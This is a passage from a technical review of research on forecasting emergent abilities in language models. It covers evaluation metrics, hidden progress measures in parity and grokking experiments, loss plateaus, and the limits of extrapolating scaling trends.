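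On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation between log-probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions in every model family. Step 2 doesn't change a rank correlation, because it keeps the models in the same order. After step 3, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75. Accuracy correlated with compute even less. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, the measures had the same order of predictability at least 82% of the time.

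Some of the drop at step 4 is unavoidable, since a score that can only be 0 or 1 cannot follow compute closely. But the large drop came at step 3, where the score is still continuous, so coarse scoring cannot be the cause. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, uses the shares from step 3 and followed compute no better than they did.

The cause is that probability moves among the wrong choices. As compute grows, the probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together, presumably because the model learns what kind of answer the question calls for. For any given probability of the correct choice, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. If the correct choice has more than 50% of the total probability given to the listed choices, the model is sure to answer correctly. If it has 40% on a four-choice question, the model is right when the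 other 60% is spread evenly and wrong when it all sits on one choice. Averaging over many questions does not cancel these shifts, because a shift between two wrong choices affects accuracy only when one of them competes with the right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of every wrong choice, separately for each question. They show that the probabilities of right and wrong choices often rise together closely enough to make this conceivable, but they don't establish whether anyone can extrapolate these trends accurately.

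### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, go further and reject the likelihood of the right option as a measure of multiple-choice skill. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can distinguish the right option from the wrong ones, and a model may assign higher probability to all of them without learning to do that. They point to earlier experiments by Xia and colleagues in which the right and wrong options both became more likely for most of training and diverged only at the end. An evaluator who tracked only the right option's likelihood would have seen steady progress long before the model could tell the options apart.

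Du and colleagues have a similar complaint about the Brier score. Imagine one model that always answers A with full confidence and another that always gives each of four options 25%. Neither has learned anything about the questions. If the correct letters are evenly distributed, the first scores 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore mean only that a model has stopped being overconfident, and only scores below 0.75 show any skill. When Du and colleagues worked out the corresponding guessing levels for the four LaMDA tasks, only the largest model beat them. (They had to assume that the published scores had been divided by the number of options.)

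Their own experiments support the objection. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals. On two collections of exam questions, one English and one Chinese, accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score stayed no better than guessing until the loss on the training text fell to a particular level. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards the guessing level.

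The objection is strong for multiple-choice tests but much weaker for open-ended questions, where the model has no list of options and its probability of writing the correct answer already accounts for every competing answer. If the correct answer to a sum becomes ten times as likely, the model will give it ten times as often when sampled.

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator could track the gap between the log-probabilities of the right option and the most likely wrong one. This would avoid mistaking familiarity with the options for skill. But it might not give much warning, because in the experiments by Xia and colleagues, a gap of this kind would have stayed small until late in training.

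### Many correct answers

The log-probability of a correct answer is less informative on open-ended tasks, which led Hu and colleagues to prefer sampling. When a task has many correct answers, the probability of one of them is only a lower limit on the success rate, and for long answers that limit is too low to be useful. Suppose a worked solution to a mathematics problem has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 80%. The model would write that exact solution about 4 times in 100 billion billion attempts, but it might still solve the problem in one attempt out of ten by using other methods or different wording.

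Hu and colleagues accept that loss on the correct answer can help predict a success rate once someone has measured the relationship between the two. Even then the relationship is loose, because in their data two programming problems with the same loss could have different success rates. They reject the claim that loss alone determines a success rate. A loss of 1.0, for example, does not imply an accuracy of 20%.

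Their own forecasts used the loss in this way for problems with too few successes. They describe it as a way to save computing time, which they would not need if they could sample every problem until the model solved it. For early detection, the weak point is extrapolating from easier problems to harder ones. The measured relationship comes from problems the model can already solve occasionally, and nobody can check it on a problem the model has never solved.

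### Whether a smooth measure is a forecast

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Barak, 2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, which is unsurprising to anyone who has been measuring the height.

Barak nevertheless denies that all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a series of steps in which a single mistake can derail the rest. By the p^L argument, the probability that all the steps succeed rises much more sharply than the probability of success at any given step. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as a reason to measure the steps, but Barak replies that we may not know what a task's steps are before anyone has solved it. Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we might then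 not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

Much of the 2023 evidence is open to this criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues stated their predictions before testing them, but the predictions concerned tasks whose jumps others had already published. None of the predictions specified a model size at which exact match would take off. Hu and colleagues reject the change of measure on related grounds. They argue that a smooth substitute does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about.

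Edit distance can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. If a model answers 2,415 when the sum is 8,415, it is off by 6,000 but has only one digit to change. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance on a BIG-Bench word-unscrambling task was not closely correlated with exact match, and that it barely separated easy questions from hard ones among the larger models. The paper also tried a measure based on the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one, but concluded that converting it back into exact match would be too noisy to be useful, even if the measure could be forecast perfectly.

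An evaluator can choose log-probability as the metric before training starts, because it requires only the correct answer and no theory of the steps that lead to it. For a question with a single correct answer, the log-probability that corresponds to a given success rate is also known in advance. A success rate of 50%, for example, corresponds to -0.69. If a series of models reaches -12, -9 and -7 on such a question, extrapolating the trend to -0.69 gives a forecast that results from later models could prove wrong.

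For multiple-choice questions and long solutions, the forecaster must learn the conversion from data. This is the second stage of the two-stage forecasts that Krajewski and colleagues compared with their direct formula, and fitting it requires models that already score above chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group of forecasters had to use a conversion from models outside their series because every model in the series scored at chance.

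Such conversions often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from the loss on training text. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Loss on the correct answer should be more closely related to the task than loss on general text, but the low rate is still a reason for caution about converting a smooth measure into a date or a model size.

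### Predicting reasoning scores from written solutions

Several recent studies apply the method to problems that require reasoning, where the evaluator has a complete worked solution and not just a final answer. In their 2025 work on the Pythia models, Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict pass@k from the likelihood of the solutions supplied with the two mathematics benchmarks. They fitted

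-log(pass@k) = ξ₀ + K₀ · (-log G)^κ

where G is the average probability that the model gives to the reference solutions, and ξ₀, K₀ and κ are constants that depend on k. The points lay closer to this curve than to one based on training compute.

When predicting the model with the most compute from models with less, however, the log-probability formula had about the same errors as the compute formula, slightly smaller for few attempts and slightly larger for many. Its fit was more stable. On school mathematics, its constants hardly changed even when the fit included only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute, while the compute formula needed models within a factor of about 30 to 300. On harder competition problems the advantage shrank, and κ was stable only over a factor of about 100.

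The formula requires the large model's own likelihood, so a forecaster who has not yet trained that model must first extrapolate the likelihood from smaller models, which adds another source of error. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that a problem probably has an enormous number of valid solutions, so it isn't obvious why the likelihood of the one in the benchmark should follow the success rate so closely. They do not know whether the relationship would hold if developers trained models to make such solutions more likely.

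One possible improvement is to give some tokens more weight than others. Most of a worked solution consists of routine words and symbols that even a weak model can predict, and only a few tokens contain the reasoning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models over solutions to six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three stronger models had written the solutions, and the researchers did not remove incorrect ones. At each token they recorded, for example, whether the solution's next token was the model's first choice, how highly the model ranked it and how uncertain the model was. They then weighted the tokens in eight ways, such as giving more weight to rare ones, which produced 80 measures.

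They selected and combined measures using four of the benchmarks and ranked the models on the other two. The table gives the average rank correlation with the models' real scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Likelihood of a solution, weighted by the stronger model's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single measure of the 80 | 0.54 |
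| Best combination of three | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

Plain likelihood thus did no better than loss on unrelated web pages, even when weighted towards tokens that the stronger model predicted with high confidence. The measure selected most often was agreement with the solution on rare tokens. Patel and colleagues also used their measures to forecast accuracy later in a training run. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, the error was about half that of the alternatives. The rankings require some benchmarks where the models' scores already differ, because those scores determine how to combine the measures. For a skill that no model has yet shown, the combination has to be worked out using other tasks.

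*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also argues that averaging over tokens hides useful information. It describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on each token of a validation text. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for conventional S-shaped curves. Because past accuracy is one of the inputs, this average does not show how well the network would do on a task whose accuracy had not yet changed.

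The hardest test for log-probability is ranking models that almost always fail. Van Adrichem and colleagues assembled seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and seven that answered between 1.7% and 3.0% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They established the true order with 4,096 attempts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on the exam, and then ranked the models by their loss on written solutions. Of the 21 pairs of models in each set, this ranking put 14 in the right order on AIME and 10 on the exam. Guessing would get 10 or 11 right on average. On AIME, two attempts per problem were enough to rank the models equally well.

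The exam result needs some caution because the true order of the seven models depends on how one defines it. Ranking them by pass@50 instead of average accuracy gave an almost unrelated order, so no measure could have matched both rankings.

Van Adrichem and colleagues use the written solution differently. They show the model part of it, with the final answer removed, and let the model finish the problem. Small models that fail without help succeed when they see enough of the solution, so their performance can be measured. The researchers fit one curve to model size and amount of help, then use it to predict how a larger model will perform with no help. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted only to unaided scores. The researchers did not compare these forecasts with forecasts from log-probability.

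In another version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. In a series of models trained to study scaling with compute, this version predicted the largest model's accuracy on school mathematics, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Repeating the smaller training runs with different seeds reduced the average error of these forecasts from 10.2 points with one seed for each training budget to 3.3 points with up to three.

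## The case for looking inside the network

Sampling and log-probability both measure a model's outputs. When a skill depends on several weights multiplied together, its effect on the output can be far smaller than any one of those weights, so an evaluator who can read the weights may see the skill developing much earlier. In the clearest example, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks learning parity make steady progress while their loss and accuracy both look flat.

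### Why a partly right guess doesn't help

Barak and colleagues write each input bit as +1 or -1, so the parity of a set of bits is their product. A network receives n inputs, only k of which matter, and must learn from examples which ones they are. With 50 inputs and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible sets.

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄, which has two of the three inputs right. The correlation between the guess and the label is the average of their product. Since x₁ and x₂ appear in both, and any input multiplied by itself is 1, the product reduces to x₃x₄. This is +1 exactly as often as -1, so the correlation is zero, the same as for a guess with no correct inputs. The correct set has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the other 19,599 sets of three inputs have a correlation of zero.

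Neural networks learn parity anyway. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network, from ordinary two-layer ones to single neurons with unusual response curves. The problems had 10 to 30 inputs, of which two to four were relevant. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In almost all cases, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly.

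### Evidence against random search

A network that searched at random until it found the right set could produce the same curve, but there would be no hidden progress to measure during the slow start.

If training were a random search with the same chance of success on every try, the most likely time for it to finish would be the first try. Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million training runs. They also found that runs with the same starting weights but different examples took off at similar times, while runs with different starting weights took off at very different times. So in these experiments, much of the information about when the take-off would happen was already in the network before training began.

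If training were a random search, a wider network should speed it up, because each neuron could search separately. Barak and colleagues tried widths of up to three million neurons and found that training time stopped improving at large widths. They concluded that training amplifies the right solution step by step, which extra neurons can't do in parallel.

### How the first gradient favours the relevant inputs

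Training amplifies a small bias in the gradient, the set of pushes that gradient descent gives to the weights. Barak and colleagues demonstrate this with a single ReLU neuron, a common type that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a version small enough to check by hand, the neuron has five inputs and all its weights start at 1. The label y is x₁x₂, and training increases the average of output times label to make the two agree.

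1. The neuron is active only when at least three of the five inputs are +1, which is true of 16 of the 32 possible inputs. On those 16, a small change in weight i changes the output in proportion to xᵢ. On the others it changes nothing.
2. The push on weight i is therefore the average of y·xᵢ over all 32 inputs, with the inactive ones counted as zero.
3. For the relevant input x₁, y·x₁ equals x₂. When most inputs are +1, x₂ is more likely to be +1 too. It is +1 in 11 of the 16 active cases and -1 in five, so the push is 6/32, or about 0.19.
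4. For the irrelevant input x₃, y·x₃ equals x₁x₂x₃. This is +1 in seven of the active cases and -1 in nine, so the push is -2/32, or about -0.06.

Training pushes the two relevant weights up three times as hard as it pushes the other three down. A single neuron of this type can't compute parity, but its first gradient already shows which inputs matter.

In general, y·xᵢ is a product of k-1 inputs if input i is relevant and of k+1 inputs if it isn't. For small k, knowing that most inputs are +1 gives more information about a product of few inputs than about a product of many. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap, after the method of writing any function of bits as a sum of parities. By their formulas, the push on a relevant weight is (n-k)/(k-1) times as large as the push on an irrelevant one. (This holds for even k. For odd k both pushes are zero, by symmetry, and the neuron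 needs an additional adjustable number, a bias, to break the tie.)

Both pushes shrink quickly as the problem grows. With 51 inputs and four relevant ones, the formulas give a push of 0.0011 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. Each example contributes -1, 0 or +1, so even an average over 380,000 examples has a random error as large as the bigger push. An observer can distinguish the relevant inputs from the first step, but only with a very large number of examples. Ordinary training accumulates the same information gradually, over many small batches.

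Barak and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks learn parity in this way, but the proof requires batches so large that the relevant inputs stand out after one step. Their experiments succeeded even with one example per step, which the proof doesn't cover. To address some of what the proof leaves out, they computed exact gradients for small problems with other starting weights and another type of neuron, and found Fourier gaps of similar size. In a neuron with a sine-shaped response, the Fourier gap grew during training.

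### Three factors instead of two

To calculate the whole slow start exactly, Barak and colleagues designed a product network. It splits the inputs into k groups with one relevant input in each, computes a weighted sum for every group and multiplies the k sums. On average over all inputs, training moves only the relevant weights, and the speed of each one equals the product of the others. If all k relevant weights start at the same value w, then

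dw/dt = w^(k-1)

With three factors, the speed is w². The reciprocal 1/w then changes at a rate of -(1/w²) · w², which is always -1, so

1/w = 1/w₀ - t

where w₀ is the starting value. If the weights start at 0.01, the reciprocal starts at 100 and reaches zero at time 100, when the weights become infinite. (They can grow without limit because this training objective always rewards a larger output. An ordinary loss would stop them.) The skill strength is the product of the three weights:

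| Share of training time | Each relevant weight | Skill strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

Halfway through, every relevant weight has doubled. Anyone who knows which weights to look at can measure this directly, with no sampling error. But the skill strength has risen by just seven millionths, so an evaluator who sees only outputs would need an enormous number of examples to notice.

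The number of factors also determines how to extrapolate. With two factors, as in the model of Nam and colleagues, early growth is exponential, so a straight line on a logarithmic plot extrapolates it well. With three factors, the growth rate itself rises, so the line predicts a date that is too late. If the weights are 0.01 at time 0 and 0.02 at time 50, a forecaster would conclude that they double every 50 units and will reach 1 at about time 332. They actually reach it at time 99. At time 75 the weights are 0.04, having doubled in 25 units, and the revised forecast of 191 is still much too late.

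A plot of 1/w would have given the correct date from the first two readings, but only if the forecaster knew there were three factors. With four factors, 1/w² falls in a straight line instead. A third accurate reading helps distinguish the cases, because a two-factor skill that doubled by time 50 would reach 0.028 by time 75, compared with 0.04 for a three-factor skill.

### Why accuracy stays near 50%

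The relevant weights also have to outgrow interference from the other inputs. In the product network, the irrelevant weights keep their starting values, and their combined contribution to each group's sum varies randomly from one example to the next. As long as this contribution is much larger than the relevant weight, the sign of the output is almost random.

Barak and colleagues proved that with three or more factors, the network spends nearly all of its training time getting from 50% to 51% accuracy. That share increases with the number of inputs. By their formulas, a network with four groups of 100 inputs, and weights that all start at 1, is below 51% accuracy for about 96% of the time it takes to reach 100%. With groups of 10,000 inputs, the figure is about 99.96%.

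Not every network has such a plateau. When Barak and colleagues used 1,000 hidden neurons that raise their input to the k-th power, and large batches, the error fell steadily from the start. Progress on the same task can therefore be hidden or visible, depending on the network that learns it.

### Measuring how far the weights have moved

*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term "progress measure" to the work on parity, which defines it broadly as any quantity computed from the state of training that carries information about the time left until success. Barak and colleagues point out that this includes trivial cases. In a search through a fixed list of possibilities, for example, the number of steps taken so far would qualify.

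One measure of hidden progress is the largest change in any weight since training began. An irrelevant weight receives random pushes in both directions, which partly cancel, so its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. A relevant weight also receives a small steady push, whose effect grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Suppose the random pushes have a typical size of 0.05 and the steady push is 0.001. After 100 steps, the random movement is about 0.5 and the steady movement only 0.1. The two are equal at about 2,500 steps, and after 40,000 steps the steady movement is 40 and the random movement about 10. With 50 inputs, the largest random movement is roughly 2.5 times the typical one, so the steady movement exceeds it only after about 15,000 steps.

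When a network trains on pure noise, nothing pushes its weights steadily in one direction, so its largest weight movement grows with the square root of the number of training steps. In the parity runs, the largest movement clearly departed from that curve while loss and accuracy still showed no progress. An observer can make this comparison without knowing which inputs are relevant, or even what the task is.

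That is also the measure's main weakness, because it indicates that the network is learning something but not what. A language model learns many things at once, so some of its weights will nearly always be moving steadily, whether or not a particular skill is developing. Barak and colleagues also did not try to describe how the measure changes over time, which a forecaster would need to know to predict when a skill will appear.

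### Following one mechanism through training

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tracked a specific mechanism instead. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

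By examining the weights of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It treats numbers as rotations around a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes a turn of k·a/113 of a full circle.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using trigonometric identities.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b - c. This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct.
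4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores -0.99, so adding the two scores clearly favours the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They then used these deletions to define two measures that they could apply to earlier stages of training.

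Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, and it measures how well the general method already works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should raise the loss little if the network has only memorized the pairs, because memorized answers don't depend on any few frequencies, but it should raise the loss a lot if the network uses the general method.

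| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on unseen pairs | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat on both | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on unseen pairs | Levels off | Keeps falling |

A circuit here is a set of weights that together carry out one computation. The circuit for addition formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary losses barely changed. The take-off came only after the circuit was complete, when the network lost its memorized answers.

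The delay in the product network arose because the new skill was too weak to show, whereas here the memorized solution masked a new skill that was already well developed. Weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks all weights and so favours whichever solution needs less weight, removed the memorized solution. With less weight decay the networks took much longer to grok, and without it or a similar rule they never did. The timing of the take-off therefore depended on a training setting as well as on how far the circuit had developed.

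Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply to one small task, took a great deal of manual work, and do not predict when the take-off will come. The measures also depend on five key frequencies identified from the finished network, so someone watching the run live would not have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to follow. Nanda and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't require this knowledge, the degree to which the weights concentrate on any small set of frequencies. It rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning.

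### Other plateaus

More recent experiments test whether internal progress causes the take-off or only accompanies it. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer on fresh data at every step, so that it had nothing to memorize. The model reads 16 numbers and has to output the sum of each neighbouring pair, as a remainder after division by 17. Each output depends on two input positions, except the first, which copies a single input. The model therefore has to learn where to direct its attention, the operation that a transformer uses to draw information from earlier positions in a sequence.

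Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that falls on the correct positions. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. Much of the increase came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling.

The researchers then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten, which shortened the plateau. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. When they gave a new network the attention weights of a finished one and trained only the later layers, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they supplied the finished network's other main parts instead. This is stronger evidence than a curve that happens to rise early, because it shows that learning where to attend was holding back the rest of the learning.

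Two other signs required no knowledge of the task. Within about 50 steps, the model began repeating itself, with about 80% of its outputs equal to the next one, and its internal states at different positions became nearly identical. Both effects weakened before the loss dropped. Gopalani and Hu also found the second effect in full-sized language models. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, an open model, the average similarity between internal states was 0.93 at training step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. But the effect appears at the very beginning of training and fades long before a model acquires most of its capabilities, so it is a poor candidate for a warning about any particular one.

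Another approach tests whether a network's internal states already contain an answer that its output does not yet use. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this with a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. At intervals during training, they recorded the activity of the hidden neurons, fitted a new output layer to it using only the training pairs, and tested that layer on unseen pairs. They never put the new layer into the network, so it did not affect training.

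In all 20 runs, the training loss varied by less than 8% between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The refitted output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose this stretch of training before starting the runs, so they couldn't have picked a favourable one afterwards. However, they used an unusual training rule in which the size of each step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. That rule keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat, so the 3,000-step lead may not carry over to standard training.

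Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, found a similar separation in two-layer networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on a target that depended on only a few directions in the input. In one set of 50 runs, the alignment between those directions and the ones to which the network was most sensitive rose from 0.028 to 0.986 (1 is perfect) within 200 steps. The error of a refitted output layer fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the network's own loss stayed near its starting value of 1. The alignment therefore gave a strong early warning, but it had almost finished rising before the loss properly began to fall, so it could indicate little about how much longer the plateau would last.

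*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) separates feature learning from falling loss experimentally. In the networks it describes, the useful features form in the first layer. Freezing the deeper layers mid-run stopped the loss from falling, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. In both cases, the first layer's alignment kept rising. Two runs can therefore show the same kind of internal progress while the loss falls in only one of them, because the loss in the other won't fall until a different part of the network changes.

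### What the observer must already know

These measures differ most in how much knowledge they require. Some need only access to the network during training. Others need the correct answers or the rule that generates them, as log-probability does. The most specific need an account of the mechanism the network will use.

| Measure | Task | What the observer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight movement | Parity | Nothing about the task |
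| Repetition and similar internal states | Sums of neighbouring numbers | Nothing about the task |
| Refitted output layer | Modular addition | The correct answers |
| Alignment with the directions that matter | Targets with few relevant directions | The rule behind the answers |
| Attention on the correct positions | Sums of neighbouring numbers | The mechanism, inferred from the task |
| Restricted and excluded loss | Modular addition | The mechanism, taken from the finished network |

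The measures that need no knowledge of the task can be used on any training run, including one that produces an unexpected skill. They can't identify the skill, so an evaluator concerned about a particular hazard would learn little from them. Restricted and excluded loss identify the skill precisely, but in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, researchers could use them only after the network had learned it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, researchers usually work in this order, analysing the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier stages of training.

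A refitted output layer looks like the most practical compromise. It requires a set of questions with known answers, which evaluators need for ordinary tests anyway, and it can detect information that the model doesn't yet use in its outputs. It can also mislead, because the new layer learns too, and with enough training examples it may solve part of the task that the model hasn't solved. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan could check their result against the network's later success, but evaluators can't do that before a take-off has happened.

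Evaluators could also work out a mechanism in one finished model and look for it in the next model during training. They wouldn't have to wait for the second run to finish, but the method works only if both models solve the task in the same way, and it can't help with a capability that no model has yet. None of these studies used such a measure to issue dated forecasts and score them for lead time and false alarms.

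## The case that early progress cannot date the take-off

An evaluator who has measured a skill during its slow start still has to extrapolate to predict when it will take off. Sceptics argue that this extrapolation can fail even if the measurements are perfect. Growth may speed up after the last measurement. Some skills may not grow at all until shortly before the take-off, and whether a particular training run acquires a skill may depend on chance.

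### Growth that speeds up

Under the task scaling law, log(-log(success rate)) falls in a straight line as log N rises, where N is the model's size. Hu and colleagues also found that the line bends on the Unnatural In-Context Learning tasks from BIG-Bench, in which a model must learn a strange rule from a few examples in its prompt. In one task it must rewrite the date 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and in another the correct answer to 10 - 10 is 20.

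Hu and colleagues used 20 questions from each of the eight tasks. On five tasks, the line became steeper as the models grew, so success rose faster than the task scaling law predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

If a skill improves faster as models get larger, a forecaster who extends a straight line from small models will predict that it takes off at a larger size than it actually does. For a hazardous skill, this is a worse error than predicting too small a size.

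### Why several steps slow growth down

A common explanation for sudden abilities is that hard tasks require several steps in a row. Hu and colleagues proved that this would bend the line the other way. Suppose each step obeys the task scaling law on its own, with step i succeeding with probability exp(-cᵢ · N^-aᵢ), and the task succeeds only if every step does. The probabilities multiply, so their negative logarithms add up:

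-log(success rate) = k₁ + k₂ + …, where kᵢ = cᵢ · N^-aᵢ

Let x = log N, and let F = log(k₁ + k₂ + …), which is the height of the line. Each kᵢ changes with x at a rate of -aᵢkᵢ, so the slope of F is

F′ = -(a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + …) / (k₁ + k₂ + …)

Apart from the minus sign, this is an average of the exponents weighted by kᵢ. As models grow, kᵢ shrinks fastest for the steps with the largest exponents, so the average moves towards the smallest exponent and the line flattens. (The second derivative of F is the variance of the exponents under the same weights, and a variance is never negative.) The line stays straight only if all the steps improve at the same rate.

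The success rate can still rise sharply on an ordinary graph, as it does when many token probabilities multiply. But the slowest-improving step increasingly limits it, so a straight-line forecast overestimates the success rate of larger models.

### Why a better circuit speeds growth up

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits that can each solve the task, and that the best one determines the success rate. If every circuit obeys the task scaling law, -log(success rate) equals the smallest kᵢ, so

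F = the smallest of the values log cᵢ - aᵢ · x

Each circuit is now a falling straight line, and F follows the lowest line. Once a steeper line crosses below a shallower one, it stays below. F can therefore switch only to a steeper line, and growth speeds up at each switch.

Here is an invented example of each case. The forecasts extend a straight line through the two smallest models.

| Model size | Two steps: actual | Two steps: forecast | Two circuits: actual | Two circuits: forecast |
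|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.03% | | 0.25% | |
| 10× | 7% | | 0.85% | |
| 100× | 27% | 42% | 15% | 2.3% |
| 1,000× | 49% | 75% | 62% | 4.9% |

(In the first case both steps start at k = 4, with exponents of 1 and 0.25. In the second, the circuits start at k = 6 and k = 30, with exponents of 0.1 and 0.6.)

The two-circuit case shows why better measurement may not help. At 10×, the second circuit alone would succeed in only 0.05% of attempts, so the first circuit's 0.85% hides it. The two smallest models lie exactly on a straight line, and even a perfect estimate of their success rates would not reveal what happens at 100×. Hu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about safety, that a curve fitted to early progress may stop applying when a stronger, unknown circuit takes over.

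### How far the data support the circuit explanation

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues fitted a smoothed two-circuit formula to their results, and it followed the points more closely than the straight line did. This is weak evidence because the formula has four adjustable numbers and the line has two. With at most seven model sizes to fit, almost any curve with two extra numbers would have come closer. They did not look for the circuits inside their models or predict a larger model's score on these tasks, and they call their validation "superficial".

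The bend could also have a cause other than a second circuit. Hu and colleagues averaged the success rates over each task's 20 questions, assuming that the questions hardly differ in difficulty. If some questions improve faster than others, the average can bend in the same way, because at low success rates the best question dominates the average just as the best circuit would. The task with sums such as 10 - 10 also showed signs of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, and performance on one of the reversal tasks improved slightly more slowly than the law predicts.

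The proof about steps is solid, but it assumes each step follows the task scaling law. If a single step accelerates, a task that contains it can accelerate too.

The best reply to the sceptics is that the acceleration in these five tasks was measurable. With enough model sizes, a forecaster can see the line steepening and conclude that a straight-line forecast dates the take-off too late, though not by how much. Lourie and colleagues found that departures from simple trends are common. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* therefore replaces the fixed formula with a network that learns from public training runs how accuracy curves tend to continue, and predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single value. Such a network can allow for bends that resemble those in past runs, but it has no basis for predicting a new kind of bend.

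### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du and colleagues argue that on some tasks there is no early trend to extrapolate. They tested their three models on twelve sets of questions throughout training. On eight sets, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose from the start as the loss on the training text fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were the English exam collection MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of those problems.

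All three model sizes followed nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one with the same loss. Du and colleagues propose defining an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They also trained 28 smaller runs, with 0.3 to 6 billion weights and at most 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on the same four sets. A forecaster who had only these smaller runs could not have predicted the rise at a loss of 2.2.

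The evidence is strongest for the two exam collections, where finer scores showed no earlier progress either. Even there, a flat score does not rule out slow growth. With about 14,000 questions, MMLU scores have a random error of roughly 0.4 percentage points, so a real advantage of half a point over guessing would be hard to detect.

For mathematics, Du and colleagues report only exact match, the kind of score most likely to hide early progress. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement on school mathematics when they gave models many attempts at each problem, so the mathematics threshold may partly reflect how coarsely the test measures progress. The loss value of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

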